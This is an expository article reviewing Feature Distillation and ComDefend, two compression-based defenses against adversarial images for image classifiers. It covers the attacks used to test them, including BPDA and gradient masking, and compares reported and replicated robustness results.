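# ComDefend and Feature Distillation as compression defenses against adversarial images

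## Adversarial images and compression defenses before 2019

Feature Distillation and ComDefend protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered in small ways so that a classifier mislabels them. Both methods compress the image before it reaches the classifier, in the hope of removing the alteration. *Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) adapts the JPEG image format for this purpose, while ComDefend, by Jia and colleagues, uses a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct images. Both papers appeared in 2019 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. By then, researchers had been trying plain JPEG as a defense for about three years and had found ways to defeat it.

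### How attackers alter an image

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples." It showed that an imperceptible perturbation could change a network's prediction almost arbitrarily. Images built to fool one network also tended to fool others, even those with a different number of layers or different training data. This makes transfer attacks possible, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and then tries it on another.

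An ordinary digital image stores each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget ε is the most an attacker may change any value, so ε = 8 allows a shift of up to 8 levels up or down. This budget caps the L∞ distance between the original and altered images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that it does not limit how many pixels change. Other attacks try to keep the L2 distance small, which is the straight-line distance between the images when each is treated as a list of numbers. Neither measure matches human perception exactly.

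Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why changes this small can matter. Take a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The budget stays fixed while n can be enormous: a color image of 224×224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are linear enough for the same arithmetic to apply, and they turned the argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

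x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label y. Its gradient, ∇ₓJ, gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the loss. FGSM takes a single step in that direction.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the gradient step. Their basic iterative method (BIM, also called I-FGSM) changes each value by a small amount, recomputes the gradient, and clips values to stay within ε of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point within ε of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on single images and reached nearly the same loss each time. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone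 would do much better. PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the boundaries between classes as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. Carlini and Wagner instead minimize the sum of the squared L2 distance from the original image and a penalty that shrinks as some wrong label's score rises relative to the right one's. Their attacks succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a retraining method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

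### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two color channels. It halves the resolution of the color channels in each direction, because people see finer detail in brightness than in color. Then it divides each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block. The transform converts the 64 pixel values into 64 DCT coefficients, each giving the strength of one frequency pattern, from a uniform tone to a fine checkerboard. Shin and Song point out in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* that the transform loses no information if the arithmetic is precise enough.

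The next step, quantization, deliberately discards information. JPEG divides each coefficient C by the matching entry Q of an 8×8 quantization table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. To reconstruct the image, the decoder multiplies by Q again and reverses the other steps. Every coefficient therefore becomes a multiple of Q, its quantization step. In the standard brightness table, the step is 16 for the uniform tone and 99 for the finest pattern, so fine detail loses the most precision. A quality setting between 0 and 100 scales the whole table. Quality 50 leaves it unchanged, 75 halves the steps and 25 doubles them.

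Rounding can erase an attacker's small change to a coefficient or magnify it, depending on the coefficient's original value. Suppose a fine-detail coefficient is 30 and its step is 99. Dividing gives 0.3, which rounds to 0, and if the attacker raises the coefficient to 40, it still rounds to 0. At the uniform-tone end, if the step is 16, raising a coefficient from 30 to 35 has no effect, because both values come back as 32. But raising it from 36 to 41 changes the result from 32 to 48, so a change of 5 becomes a change of 16.

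Researchers had two reasons to expect JPEG compression to remove adversarial perturbations. JPEG discards much of the detail that human eyes don't rely on, and adversarial perturbations are designed to escape human notice. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) added a geometric argument. Most image classifiers learn from JPEG files, so their training images all lie within the set of images that JPEG can produce. A perturbation almost certainly moves an image out of that set, where the classifier has had no training, and recompression brings it back. But recompression returns the image close to the original only if the perturbation is roughly perpendicular to the set, which nobody had shown.

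*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributed the benefit of compression mainly to suppressing high frequencies. But Liu and colleagues found that FGSM perturbations are spread almost randomly over all 64 frequencies, including the low ones, which JPEG changes little.

### JPEG as a defense, 2016 to 2017

In early tests on weak attacks, Kurakin and colleagues built adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 16 and counted how many lost their effect after processing. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could each undo up to 80 or 90% of the images from iterative attacks, but never all of them. Images from FGSM, a cruder attack, kept their effect more often. Iterative attacks seem to depend on delicate adjustments between pixels that processing easily disrupts.

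Dziugaite and colleagues instead varied the budget of their attacks on OverFeat, a network trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and then compressed the attacked images with JPEG at quality 75. OverFeat labeled 58% of the original images correctly. FGSM with a budget of 1 cut that to 23%, and JPEG raised it to 48%. With a budget of 5, JPEG raised accuracy only from 11% to 26%, and with a budget of 10, from 9% to 17%. An untrained eye can barely see even the largest of these perturbations, so a defense that works only at a budget of 1 is of little use.

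They also ran a control in which they took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels, and added them back as noise. Accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1 fell to 7%, compared with 23% with no treatment. JPEG's benefit therefore depended on where its changes fell and not just on their disturbing the perturbation, but they could not explain why placement mattered.

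Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared JPEG compression with more elaborate treatments. Total variance minimization keeps a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the smoothest image consistent with them. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches in a database of a million taken from clean photographs. Guo and colleagues computed their attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, and then applied the treatments. With either of the two new methods, the network labeled 30 to 40% of attacked images correctly. When they retrained the network on quilted images, quilting withstood 80 to 90% of the same attacks.

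The retrained networks performed worse when Guo and colleagues attacked them directly, even though the attacks still did not account for the treatment. JPEG was a weak defense in that test, while quilting and total variance minimization let the networks classify up to half of the images correctly. Guo and colleagues attributed the difference to randomness, since JPEG always treats the same image in the same way. They argued that a strong defense should be both random and non-differentiable, so that an attacker cannot compute gradients through it.

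### Getting a gradient through the rounding

Rounding during compression is an obstacle to gradient-based attacks. A small change to a coefficient usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the slope of the rounding function is zero except at the jumps between values, where it is undefined. An attacker who wants the gradient of the whole pipeline has to multiply the classifier's gradient by the slope of the compression step. The product is zero nearly everywhere, which leaves FGSM and PGD with no direction to follow.

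Shin and Song got around this in 2017 by replacing round(x) with round(x) + (x − round(x))³, which never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125 and has a usable slope almost everywhere. All the other steps of JPEG are easy to differentiate, so the attacker can run BIM on the classifier and the compression together. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, using BIM with ten steps and a budget of 3. The first row gives clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images classified correctly with the defense in place. The other rows give robust accuracy, the same share for attacked images.

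| Attack computed on | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Bare classifier | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| Classifier with JPEG at quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| All four versions at once | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

JPEG compression at quality 25 seems to defend reasonably well against an attacker who ignores the compression, but it lowers clean accuracy by ten points. An attacker who knows the quality setting can reduce the defended classifier's accuracy to nearly zero, as the quality-50 result shows, though the resulting images work poorly at other settings. The attacker can overcome this limitation by attacking all four versions together, so keeping the setting secret helps the defender very little.

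Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a method that does not require the attacker to rebuild the defense at all. They call it Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Write f for the classifier and g for the defense in front of it, so that the protected system computes f(g(x)). The attacker runs the current image x̂ through the real defense and then through the classifier. On the way back, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the compressed image g(x̂) and applies it to x̂ directly, as though g had returned its input untouched:

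∇ₓf(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓf(x) at x = g(x̂)

Compression is only usable as a preprocessing step g if its output looks much like its input. Since g(x) ≈ x, an attacker can substitute the identity function for g when computing gradients. The individual gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors matter little over many iterations. If the identity is too crude a substitute, the attacker can use any other smooth function that resembles g. The attacker still has to run the real defense in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became far weaker or failed completely.

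They tried BPDA on the treatments Guo and colleagues had tested. The identity rule was enough for JPEG. For quilting and total variance minimization, they also averaged gradients over many random draws to handle the randomness. The strongest of these defenses fell to 0% accuracy at the smallest perturbation size Guo and colleagues had considered.

This kind of failure is called gradient masking, in which a defense makes gradients useless to the attacker without making the classifier's decisions more stable. Athalye and colleagues found it in seven of the nine defenses they examined from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and broke six of those completely and one in part. Signs of it they listed include one-step attacks beating iterative ones, attacks that use no gradients beating attacks with full access to the model, and attacks failing on some images even with no limit on how much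 they can change them. Without that limit, an attack should always be able to change an image's label.

### What the attacker knows

A robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker was assumed to know, and papers use conflicting terms for this. Guo and colleagues, followed by Liu and colleagues, use "gray-box" for an attacker who has the classifier's full design and weights but is unaware of the defense. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, call that same attacker "black-box" and use "gray-box" for one who knows about the defense and can run images through it but cannot compute gradients through it.

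| What the attacker has | Liu and colleagues | Räber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A substitute model only | black-box | no separate term |
| The classifier, but no knowledge of the defense | gray-box | black-box |
| The classifier, and the ability to run the defense forward | no separate term | gray-box |
| The classifier and the defense in full | white-box | white-box |

The attacker in the second row can more plainly be called "defense-unaware", because they compute the perturbation on the classifier alone, without the preprocessing. The attacker in the third row is more dangerous than they sound, because BPDA with the identity rule only needs to run the defense forward.

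Guo and colleagues criticized other defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works. But their own experiments assumed an adversary who did not know about the image treatment. Athalye and colleagues wanted every defense paper to include an adaptive attack, which researchers design specifically against their own defense after finalizing it. Withstanding such an attack still does not prove a defense secure, because a different attack might break it.

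## Feature Distillation, a JPEG variant tuned for neural networks

Liu and colleagues posted the first version of Feature Distillation in March 2018. They first measured how poorly JPEG suits a neural network. They trained MobileNet, a classifier small enough to run on a phone, on ImageNet photographs saved at JPEG quality 100, then attacked it with FGSM and compressed the attacked images. At quality 50, the strongest compression in this test, 62% of the attacks still succeeded, and accuracy on unattacked images dropped by about 8 percentage points.

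Liu and colleagues traced JPEG's weakness as a defense to its quantization table, which rounds low frequencies only lightly even though FGSM perturbations affect all 64 frequencies. Even at quality 90, the quantization step is about 3 for a block's uniform tone and 20 for its finest pattern. Compressing harder to remove the low-frequency part of a perturbation also removes fine detail that a network trained on sharp photographs relies on. They therefore kept JPEG's blocks, transform and rounding but replaced the table.

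### How large the step must be

The DCT is linear, so each coefficient of an attacked image is the original coefficient plus the coefficient of the perturbation. To choose a step, the defender needs to know how large the second term can get. A DCT coefficient is a weighted sum of the 64 pixel values in a block, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. The sizes of 64 such weights can add up to 8 at most. If the attacker changes no pixel by more than ε, the perturbation's coefficient C_δ therefore stays within

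|C_δ| ≤ 8ε

The uniform-tone coefficient can reach this limit. Its weights are all 1/8, so raising all 64 pixels by ε raises the coefficient by 64 × ε/8 = 8ε.

Rounding turns a coefficient into zero if it is smaller than half the quantization step (QS). A perturbation on its own would therefore disappear at every frequency if half the step exceeded 8ε, which gives the rule behind Feature Distillation:

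QS > 16ε

For example, the uniform tone's coefficient is eight times the block's average brightness, so a step of QS spaces the possible averages QS/8 levels apart. The rule makes this gap larger than 2ε. If the average starts at one of these values, a shift of ε in either direction cannot move it past the midpoint to the next one.

In practice, a coefficient rarely starts on a permitted value, because the defender rounds the sum of the image and the perturbation. With a step of 30, a coefficient of 44 rounds to 30, but if the attacker adds 2, it rounds to 60, so a change of 2 becomes a change of 30. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors like this can do more harm than the original perturbation.

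A larger step makes such jumps rarer but bigger. If the original coefficients were spread evenly, these two effects would cancel. A change of 2 would cause a jump of 30 one time in 15, so the average change would still be 2. On real photographs, compression reduces the average change because many coefficients, especially those for fine detail, are close to zero and far from the first midpoint at 15.

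### One pass or two

The one-pass mode is for images that arrive as ordinary JPEG files. After the decoder restores the DCT coefficients, the defender divides them by the new table, rounds them and multiplies them by the same table. The decoder then rebuilds the pixels and passes the image to the classifier.

The two-pass mode requires control over how the image was first compressed, for example inside a camera. The camera uses the new table in place of JPEG's, and the defender applies the same table again just before classification. In the example above, the camera turns the original 44 into 30. If an attacker then raises the 30 to 32, the second pass rounds it back to 30. The same rounding removes any change smaller than 15.

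The rule QS > 16ε is now a guarantee, because every clean coefficient starts on a multiple of the step. Both passes must use the same table and the same 8×8 blocks. Cropping or resizing the image between passes would generally move the coefficients off those multiples.

The guarantee also depends on the attacker acting after the first quantization. If the attacker raises the coefficient from 44 to 46 before the camera compresses the image, the first pass rounds it to 60 and the second leaves it at 60. A second rounding to the same grid has no effect, so the two-pass mode loses its advantage.

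The two-pass mode therefore suits a system in which someone might tamper with images between a trusted camera and the classifier, but not a website that accepts uploads, which never has a clean version to quantize first. Liu and colleagues introduce their work with the danger of self-driving cars misreading road signs because of adversarial images captured by the camera, and there too the alteration comes before any compression.

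### Two bands of frequencies

Large steps also damage clean images. In the 2018 version, Liu and colleagues found that a step of 40 at every frequency lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points, which they considered unacceptable. They looked for frequencies where a smaller step would recover the most accuracy.

Liu and colleagues started from the gradient of the network's output with respect to one frequency pattern. By the chain rule, this gradient equals the network's sensitivity to a pixel multiplied by the pattern's DCT coefficient, so patterns with large coefficients should matter more to the classification. To find these patterns, they split images into blocks and computed the standard deviation of all the coefficients for each frequency. The coefficients average about zero, so a large standard deviation means the pattern is often strong.

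The 15 frequencies with the largest standard deviations get a step of 20, and the other 49 get a step of 30. Liu and colleagues chose these values by experiment. With a single step for all frequencies, one-pass robust accuracy and clean accuracy crossed somewhere between steps of 20 and 40. Using the smaller step for 15 frequencies kept the loss of clean accuracy to about one point.

In ordinary photographs, coefficients tend to shrink as frequency rises, so most of the 15 are probably low frequencies. If so, the new table still favors low frequencies, but much less strongly than JPEG does. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes the method as preserving high frequencies to protect clean accuracy, which is true compared with standard JPEG.

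The rule QS > 16ε guarantees removal only for budgets below 1.25 levels at a step of 20, and below about 1.9 levels at a step of 30. Pixel values are whole numbers, so the guarantee covers only single-level changes across the whole table. Liu and colleagues tuned the table on FGSM with a budget of about 2 levels, which already exceeds both limits. The same guarantee for a budget of 8 levels, a common choice in tests, would require a step above 128, which would restrict a block's average brightness to values at least 16 levels apart.

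This bound is for the worst case. If the attacker raised and lowered pixels at random, a typical coefficient would change by about ε rather than 8ε, and the table could remove perturbations well above the guaranteed size. But an attacker who knows the table can concentrate the change in a few patterns.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule with FGSM at five budgets between about 1.3 and 3.8 levels. The rule gives steps from 20.5 to 61 for these budgets, and robust accuracy reached 100% at about those steps. This supports the rule's arithmetic for small FGSM perturbations, but the table they adopted uses smaller steps than the rule gives for most of those budgets.

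### Results against defense-unaware attacks

For their main comparison, Liu and colleagues attacked MobileNet without accounting for the preprocessing. They measured clean accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. They attacked only the first 100 of these that the network classified correctly, so robust accuracy in the table below can exceed clean accuracy.

The three Carlini-Wagner (CW) attacks respectively minimize the L2 distance, the number of changed pixels (L0) and the largest change to any value (L∞). Bit-depth reduction stores each color value with fewer bits, here five, which leaves 32 possible levels.

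| Defense | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW L2 | CW L0 | CW L∞ | Average robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 11% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 69.5% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 2% | 0% | 21% | 68% | 7% | 33% | 22% | 69.4% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 5% | 9% | 9% | 68% | 5% | 32% | 21% | 69% |
| Image quilting | 48% | 61% | 47% | 50% | 48% | 49% | 50.5% | 63.5% |
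| Total variance minimization | 33% | 42% | 68% | 77% | 49% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Feature Distillation, one pass | 13% | 35% | 63% | 86% | 61% | 78% | 56% | 68.5% |
| Feature Distillation, two passes | 92% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 58% | 99% | 91% | 68.5% |

The two-pass mode has the best average by a wide margin and lowers clean accuracy by only one point. Most of that margin depends on the defender having quantized the image before the attack. With one pass, robust accuracy against FGSM is 13%, compared with 92% for two passes and 48% for quilting.

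On average, the one-pass mode does slightly worse than total variance minimization, but it keeps 8.5 points more clean accuracy. Feature Distillation is also far faster, at 0.16 seconds per image, compared with 32 seconds for quilting and 39 seconds for total variance minimization.

A second pass failed to help only against the L0 attack, which changes few pixels but may change them a great deal. Altering a single pixel by 200 levels can move some DCT coefficients by almost 50, while a quantization step of 30 can absorb a change of only 15.

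Liu and colleagues do not give the perturbation budgets for the attacks in this comparison, so readers cannot tell from the results how quickly protection weakens as perturbations grow. They set JPEG to quality 90 to compare defenses that lose no more than about one percentage point of clean accuracy. Heavier JPEG compression would have stopped more attacks but reduced clean accuracy further.

They also tried a transfer attack, computing the perturbations on a MobileNet trained on ordinary images and applying them to another trained on images processed with Feature Distillation. Average robust accuracy was 81% with one pass and 99% with two. *Beware the Black-Box* calls this attacker extremely limited because it could not query the defended classifier to label training data for the substitute model.

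### The authors' BPDA test

Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defense. They ran 100 iterations of BPDA, using code released by Athalye and colleagues, against Inception v3, a larger classifier. They tested only the defense's one-pass mode, first as designed and then with all steps doubled and tripled.

| Defense | Robust accuracy under BPDA | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 78% |
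| Bit-depth reduction | 0% | 77% |
| Image quilting | 0% | 72% |
| Total variance minimization | 0% | 68% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0% | 74% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 34% | 68% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 45% | 61% |
| Feature Distillation, steps 20 and 30 | 10% | 77% |
| Feature Distillation, steps 40 and 60 | 42% | 76% |
| Feature Distillation, steps 60 and 90 | 60% | 74% |

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues report about 60% accuracy against this attack and a loss of about 1% on clean images, but no single setting achieved both. With the normal steps, clean accuracy fell by one point, but robust accuracy was only 10%. With the tripled steps, robust accuracy was 60%, but clean accuracy fell by four points. The 56% average against attacks that did not account for the defense came from the normal steps. That average and the 10% under BPDA come from different classifiers, but the gap suggests that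 the defense depended heavily on the attacker not knowing about it.

The test does support the narrower claim that the new table loses less clean accuracy than JPEG's. In a supplement, Liu and colleagues compared the visual quality of three images compressed both ways. With tripled steps, Feature Distillation distorted them about as much as JPEG at quality 20, but it had 60% robust accuracy under BPDA and 74% clean accuracy, compared with 34% and 68% for JPEG.

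It is harder to tell how much protection the 60% represents. Liu and colleagues do not state how much BPDA was allowed to change the images, and any robust accuracy figure depends on that limit. The attack may also have weakened as compression got stronger, because BPDA's identity rule becomes less accurate. Some of the rise from 10% to 60% could therefore be gradient masking.

Liu and colleagues tested only BPDA, although a stronger test was available. The smooth rounding function that Shin and Song had used against JPEG works with any quantization table, so an attacker could use it to compute gradients through Feature Distillation.

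### Later BPDA tests

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, reimplemented Feature Distillation and attacked it with BPDA. They used Inception v3 and 100 ImageNet images it had classified correctly. They limited the perturbation's root-mean-square size to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 levels out of 255. After 50 rounds, robust accuracy with Feature Distillation was around 40%, while the five other preprocessing defenses in the comparison, including standard JPEG, had all fallen below 5%.

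These were targeted attacks, which succeed only if the classifier gives one particular wrong label, here chosen at random. Fewer than 20% succeeded, but accuracy was about 40%, so roughly 40% or more of the images must have received some other wrong label. An attacker who aimed for any wrong label would probably have caused even more errors.

A summary table in the same paper lists 10% robust accuracy for Feature Distillation at the perturbation limit. The table combines Qiu and colleagues' own measurements with results from other papers, so this figure may repeat the 10% that Liu and colleagues reported for their normal steps.

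The reimplementation also may not match the original. Structural similarity (SSIM) measures image quality and equals 1 for identical images. Liu and colleagues reported values from 0.93 to 0.97 with their normal steps and at least 0.84 with tripled steps, while Qiu and colleagues measured 0.43 for their version. Qiu and colleagues also appear to have read the doubled and tripled settings as applying the compression two or three times, whereas Liu and colleagues meant multiplying the steps.

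In *A Data Augmentation-based Defense Method Against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks*, Zeng, Qiu and colleagues report the same 40% accuracy after 50 rounds and the same SSIM, 0.4310, so their result probably comes from the same implementation and adds little independent evidence. Their quality measurements correspond to a typical error of about 32 levels per color value, compared with 5 to 9 levels in the three images that Liu and colleagues published. Compression that changes an image this much makes BPDA's approximation poor, which could by itself explain why the attack progressed slowly.

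Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows that an attacker can sometimes get past this version without approximating its gradient. They followed the compression with a random distortion of the image. The attacker ignored the compression, computed perturbations against only the distortion and the classifier, and kept trying until one worked with the compression included. The targeted attack succeeded on 40% of images after 50 rounds and on 90% after 10,000, which took about 20 hours.

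## ComDefend, a learned compression and reconstruction network

*ComDefend* (Jia, Wei and colleagues, 2018) replaces the whole JPEG format with two neural networks, whereas Feature Distillation changes only one of JPEG's tables. The networks learn from clean images what to keep and what to discard. Neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a compact code can leave out a lot and still allow a good reconstruction. Jia and colleagues regard an adversarial perturbation as part of the redundant detail that such a code drops.

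ComDefend requires no changes to the classifier and no adversarial images for training. The main defense the paper compares it with, the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), is a neural network trained on 210,000 clean and adversarial images to remove perturbations. HGD won a defense competition at the machine learning conference NIPS in 2017.

### From pixels to bits and back

The encoder has nine convolutional layers. Each layer computes each pixel's new values from the 3×3 neighborhood around it in the previous layer. The number of values per pixel grows from 3 to 256 and then shrinks to 12, while the width and height of the image stay the same. A sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps each of the 12 values to between 0 and 1. ComDefend then rounds each value to 0 or 1, so each pixel takes up 12 bits instead of the original 24.

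The decoder, a second network of nine layers, turns the 12 bits per pixel back into three color values. The classifier receives the rebuilt image.

Nine layers of 3×3 filters reach nine pixels in every direction, so each bit of the code depends on a 19×19 area of the image. The decoder has the same reach, so a rebuilt pixel can depend on input pixels up to 18 positions away, whereas JPEG confines a change in brightness to one 8×8 block.

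Jia and colleagues trained the two networks together to minimize a joint loss:

L(θ₁, θ₂) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Res(θ₂, Com(θ₁, x) + φ) − x‖² + λ‖Com(θ₁, x)‖²

Com is the encoder with weights θ₁, Res is the decoder with weights θ₂, x is a clean image, N is the number of images and φ is random Gaussian noise. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the squared size of the code, and it favors codes with many zeros.

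The noise reduces the information lost to rounding. Without it, the encoder can store information in small differences between values, such as 0.57 for one brightness and 0.59 for another. The decoder learns to rely on these differences, but rounding removes them. Jia and colleagues found that rounding a code learned without noise lost the main structure of the image.

Jia and colleagues therefore added noise to the encoder's output during training, just before the sigmoid. They set the noise parameter to 20 and describe it as a variance, which makes the typical size of the noise about 4.5. If the encoder outputs 1, the sigmoid would turn it into 0.73 without noise. Typical noise can move the 1 to −3.5 or 5.5, which makes the code value 0.03 or 0.996, so the value carries almost no information to the decoder. If the encoder outputs 20 instead, the same noise leaves a code value of almost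 exactly 1. To get information past the noise reliably, the encoder has to output large positive or negative numbers. The sigmoid turns these into values near 1 or 0, so rounding them changes very little. In the published examples, images rebuilt from rounded codes looked as good as images rebuilt from unrounded ones.

Jia and colleagues trained ComDefend on the 50,000 clean training images of CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 color images in ten classes. They chose λ and the noise parameter by measuring how well a ResNet-50 classified 1,000 clean images after reconstruction, without considering robust accuracy. The best combination, λ = 0.0001 and a noise parameter of 20, gave 91.8% accuracy. With the same noise and λ = 0, accuracy was 91.5%, so the penalty on the code's size contributed little to accuracy.

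### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at perturbation budgets of 2, 8 and 16. PixelDefend, another preprocessing defense, uses a model of the distribution of clean images to purify an attacked one. Adversarial training adds attacked images to the classifier's training data.

| Defense | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
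| None | 92% | 39 / 20 / 18% | 8 / 0 / 0% | 21 / 1 / 1% | 17 / 0 / 0% |
| Adversarial training on BIM | 87% | 80 / 52 / 34% | 74 / 32 / 6% | 79 / 48 / 25% | 76 / 42 / 8% |
| PixelDefend | 85–88% | 73 / 46 / 24% | 71 / 46 / 25% | 80 / 80 / 80% | 78 / 78 / 78% |
| ComDefend at test time only | 91% | 86 / 84 / 83% | 78 / 41 / 34% | 88 / 88 / 88% | 89 / 87 / 87% |
| ComDefend in training and at test time | 92% | 89 / 89 / 87% | 84 / 47 / 40% | 90 / 90 / 90% | 91 / 90 / 90% |

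ComDefend lowers clean accuracy by one point and almost eliminates the effect of three of the four attacks. Training the classifier on reconstructed images as well recovers the lost point and adds 2 to 6 points of robust accuracy. The fourth attack, BIM, gets past ComDefend on more than half the images at a budget of 8, and PixelDefend does slightly better against it. PixelDefend's lead against BIM is much larger on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, where it scores 85% to ComDefend's 70% at the same budget.

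The reported figures are also inconsistent. Jia and colleagues give robust accuracy against the strongest BIM attack as 31% in their text but 34% in their table. For the retrained classifier, the text again gives 31%, but the table gives 40%.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ComDefend lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76% to 67%. At perturbation budgets of 8 to 20, robust accuracy was 56% against FGSM and between 52 and 54% against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Against BIM it was 10 to 12%, compared with 36% for HGD. HGD may have done better because it was trained on adversarial images, but its clean accuracy in this test was 54%.

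The differences between attacks make sense if the attacker computed every perturbation on the undefended classifier. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so the resulting images lie just past the boundary between two classes, and almost any disturbance can push them back. BIM uses its whole perturbation budget to move the image further into the wrong class, so a perturbation that only partly survives compression can still be enough to fool the classifier.

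### What the attacks took into account

Jia and colleagues do not say whether any of their attacks computed gradients through ComDefend. They describe compressing and reconstructing adversarial images before passing them to the classifier, which suggests they made the images beforehand. *Beware the Black-Box* nevertheless describes these tests as white-box. It lists the defense and its trained networks as part of the released code, but no attack on the two together.

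The label "white-box" does not establish that an attacker knows about the defense, because authors have often used it for attackers who know only the classifier. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, objected to this usage and pointed out that even the HGD paper concedes that its "white-box" attackers are oblivious to the defense. They argued that security against such an attacker has no practical use, since any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place.

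The Carlini-Wagner attack has no cap on the size of the change, so it should nearly always succeed. If Jia and colleagues had run it on ComDefend and the classifier together, 87% robust accuracy would mean that the rounding had blocked the gradient. If they ran it on the classifier alone, the result is little evidence of how well ComDefend resists an attacker who knows about it. In either case, the 87% does not measure how stable the defended classifier's decisions are.

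A later replication suggests that the attacks targeted only the classifier. In *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran the released ComDefend code against attackers who did not know about the defense. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet images with the deeper ResNet-101. The table compares the two sets of results, with a budget of 8 for FGSM and BIM.

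| Attack | Jia and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Ding and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Jia and colleagues, ImageNet | Ding and colleagues, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 89.5% | 67% | 81% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 87% | 86% | 54% | 78% |
| BIM | 41% | 37% | 12% | 4% |
| FGSM | 84% | 51% | 56% | 13% |

On CIFAR-10, the two teams' BIM and Carlini-Wagner figures nearly match, as they should if both teams attacked the undefended classifier, but their FGSM figures differ. In the original tests, robust accuracy against FGSM barely changed as the budget rose from 2 to 16. Ding and colleagues found that it fell from 73% at a budget of 2 to 51% at a budget of 8, even though their version of the attack did less damage to the undefended classifier. The two teams trained or obtained their classifiers separately, which may explain part of the difference.

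Ding and colleagues also tested ComDefend against DDN, another attack that keeps the L2 distance small. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% against DDN, compared with 86% against Carlini-Wagner, so some small perturbations are harder to remove than the original results suggest.

The defense did worse in their ImageNet tests. The model correctly classified 2.8% of images under PGD with a budget of 8, and 0.6% under a version of BIM with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Neither attack was adapted to ComDefend, so the defense fails on large photographs even against ordinary multi-step attacks.

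### The search-space argument

Jia and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that compression should offer protection, because it reduces the number of possible images and so the space an attacker can search. They count 32 × 32 × 2⁸ × 2⁸ × 2⁸ images before compression (about 17 billion) and 32 × 32 × 2⁴ × 2⁴ × 2⁴ after it (about 4 million).

Those totals are too small because they multiply the number of pixels by the number of colors a pixel can have. Each pixel can take any color independently, so the number of colors should instead be multiplied by itself once for each of the 1,024 pixels. A CIFAR-10 image occupies 32 × 32 × 24 = 24,576 bits, which allows 2^24,576 images. The code occupies 12,288 bits, which allows 2^12,288, a number with about 3,700 digits. Compression therefore removes nearly all possible images but still leaves far more than any attacker could need.

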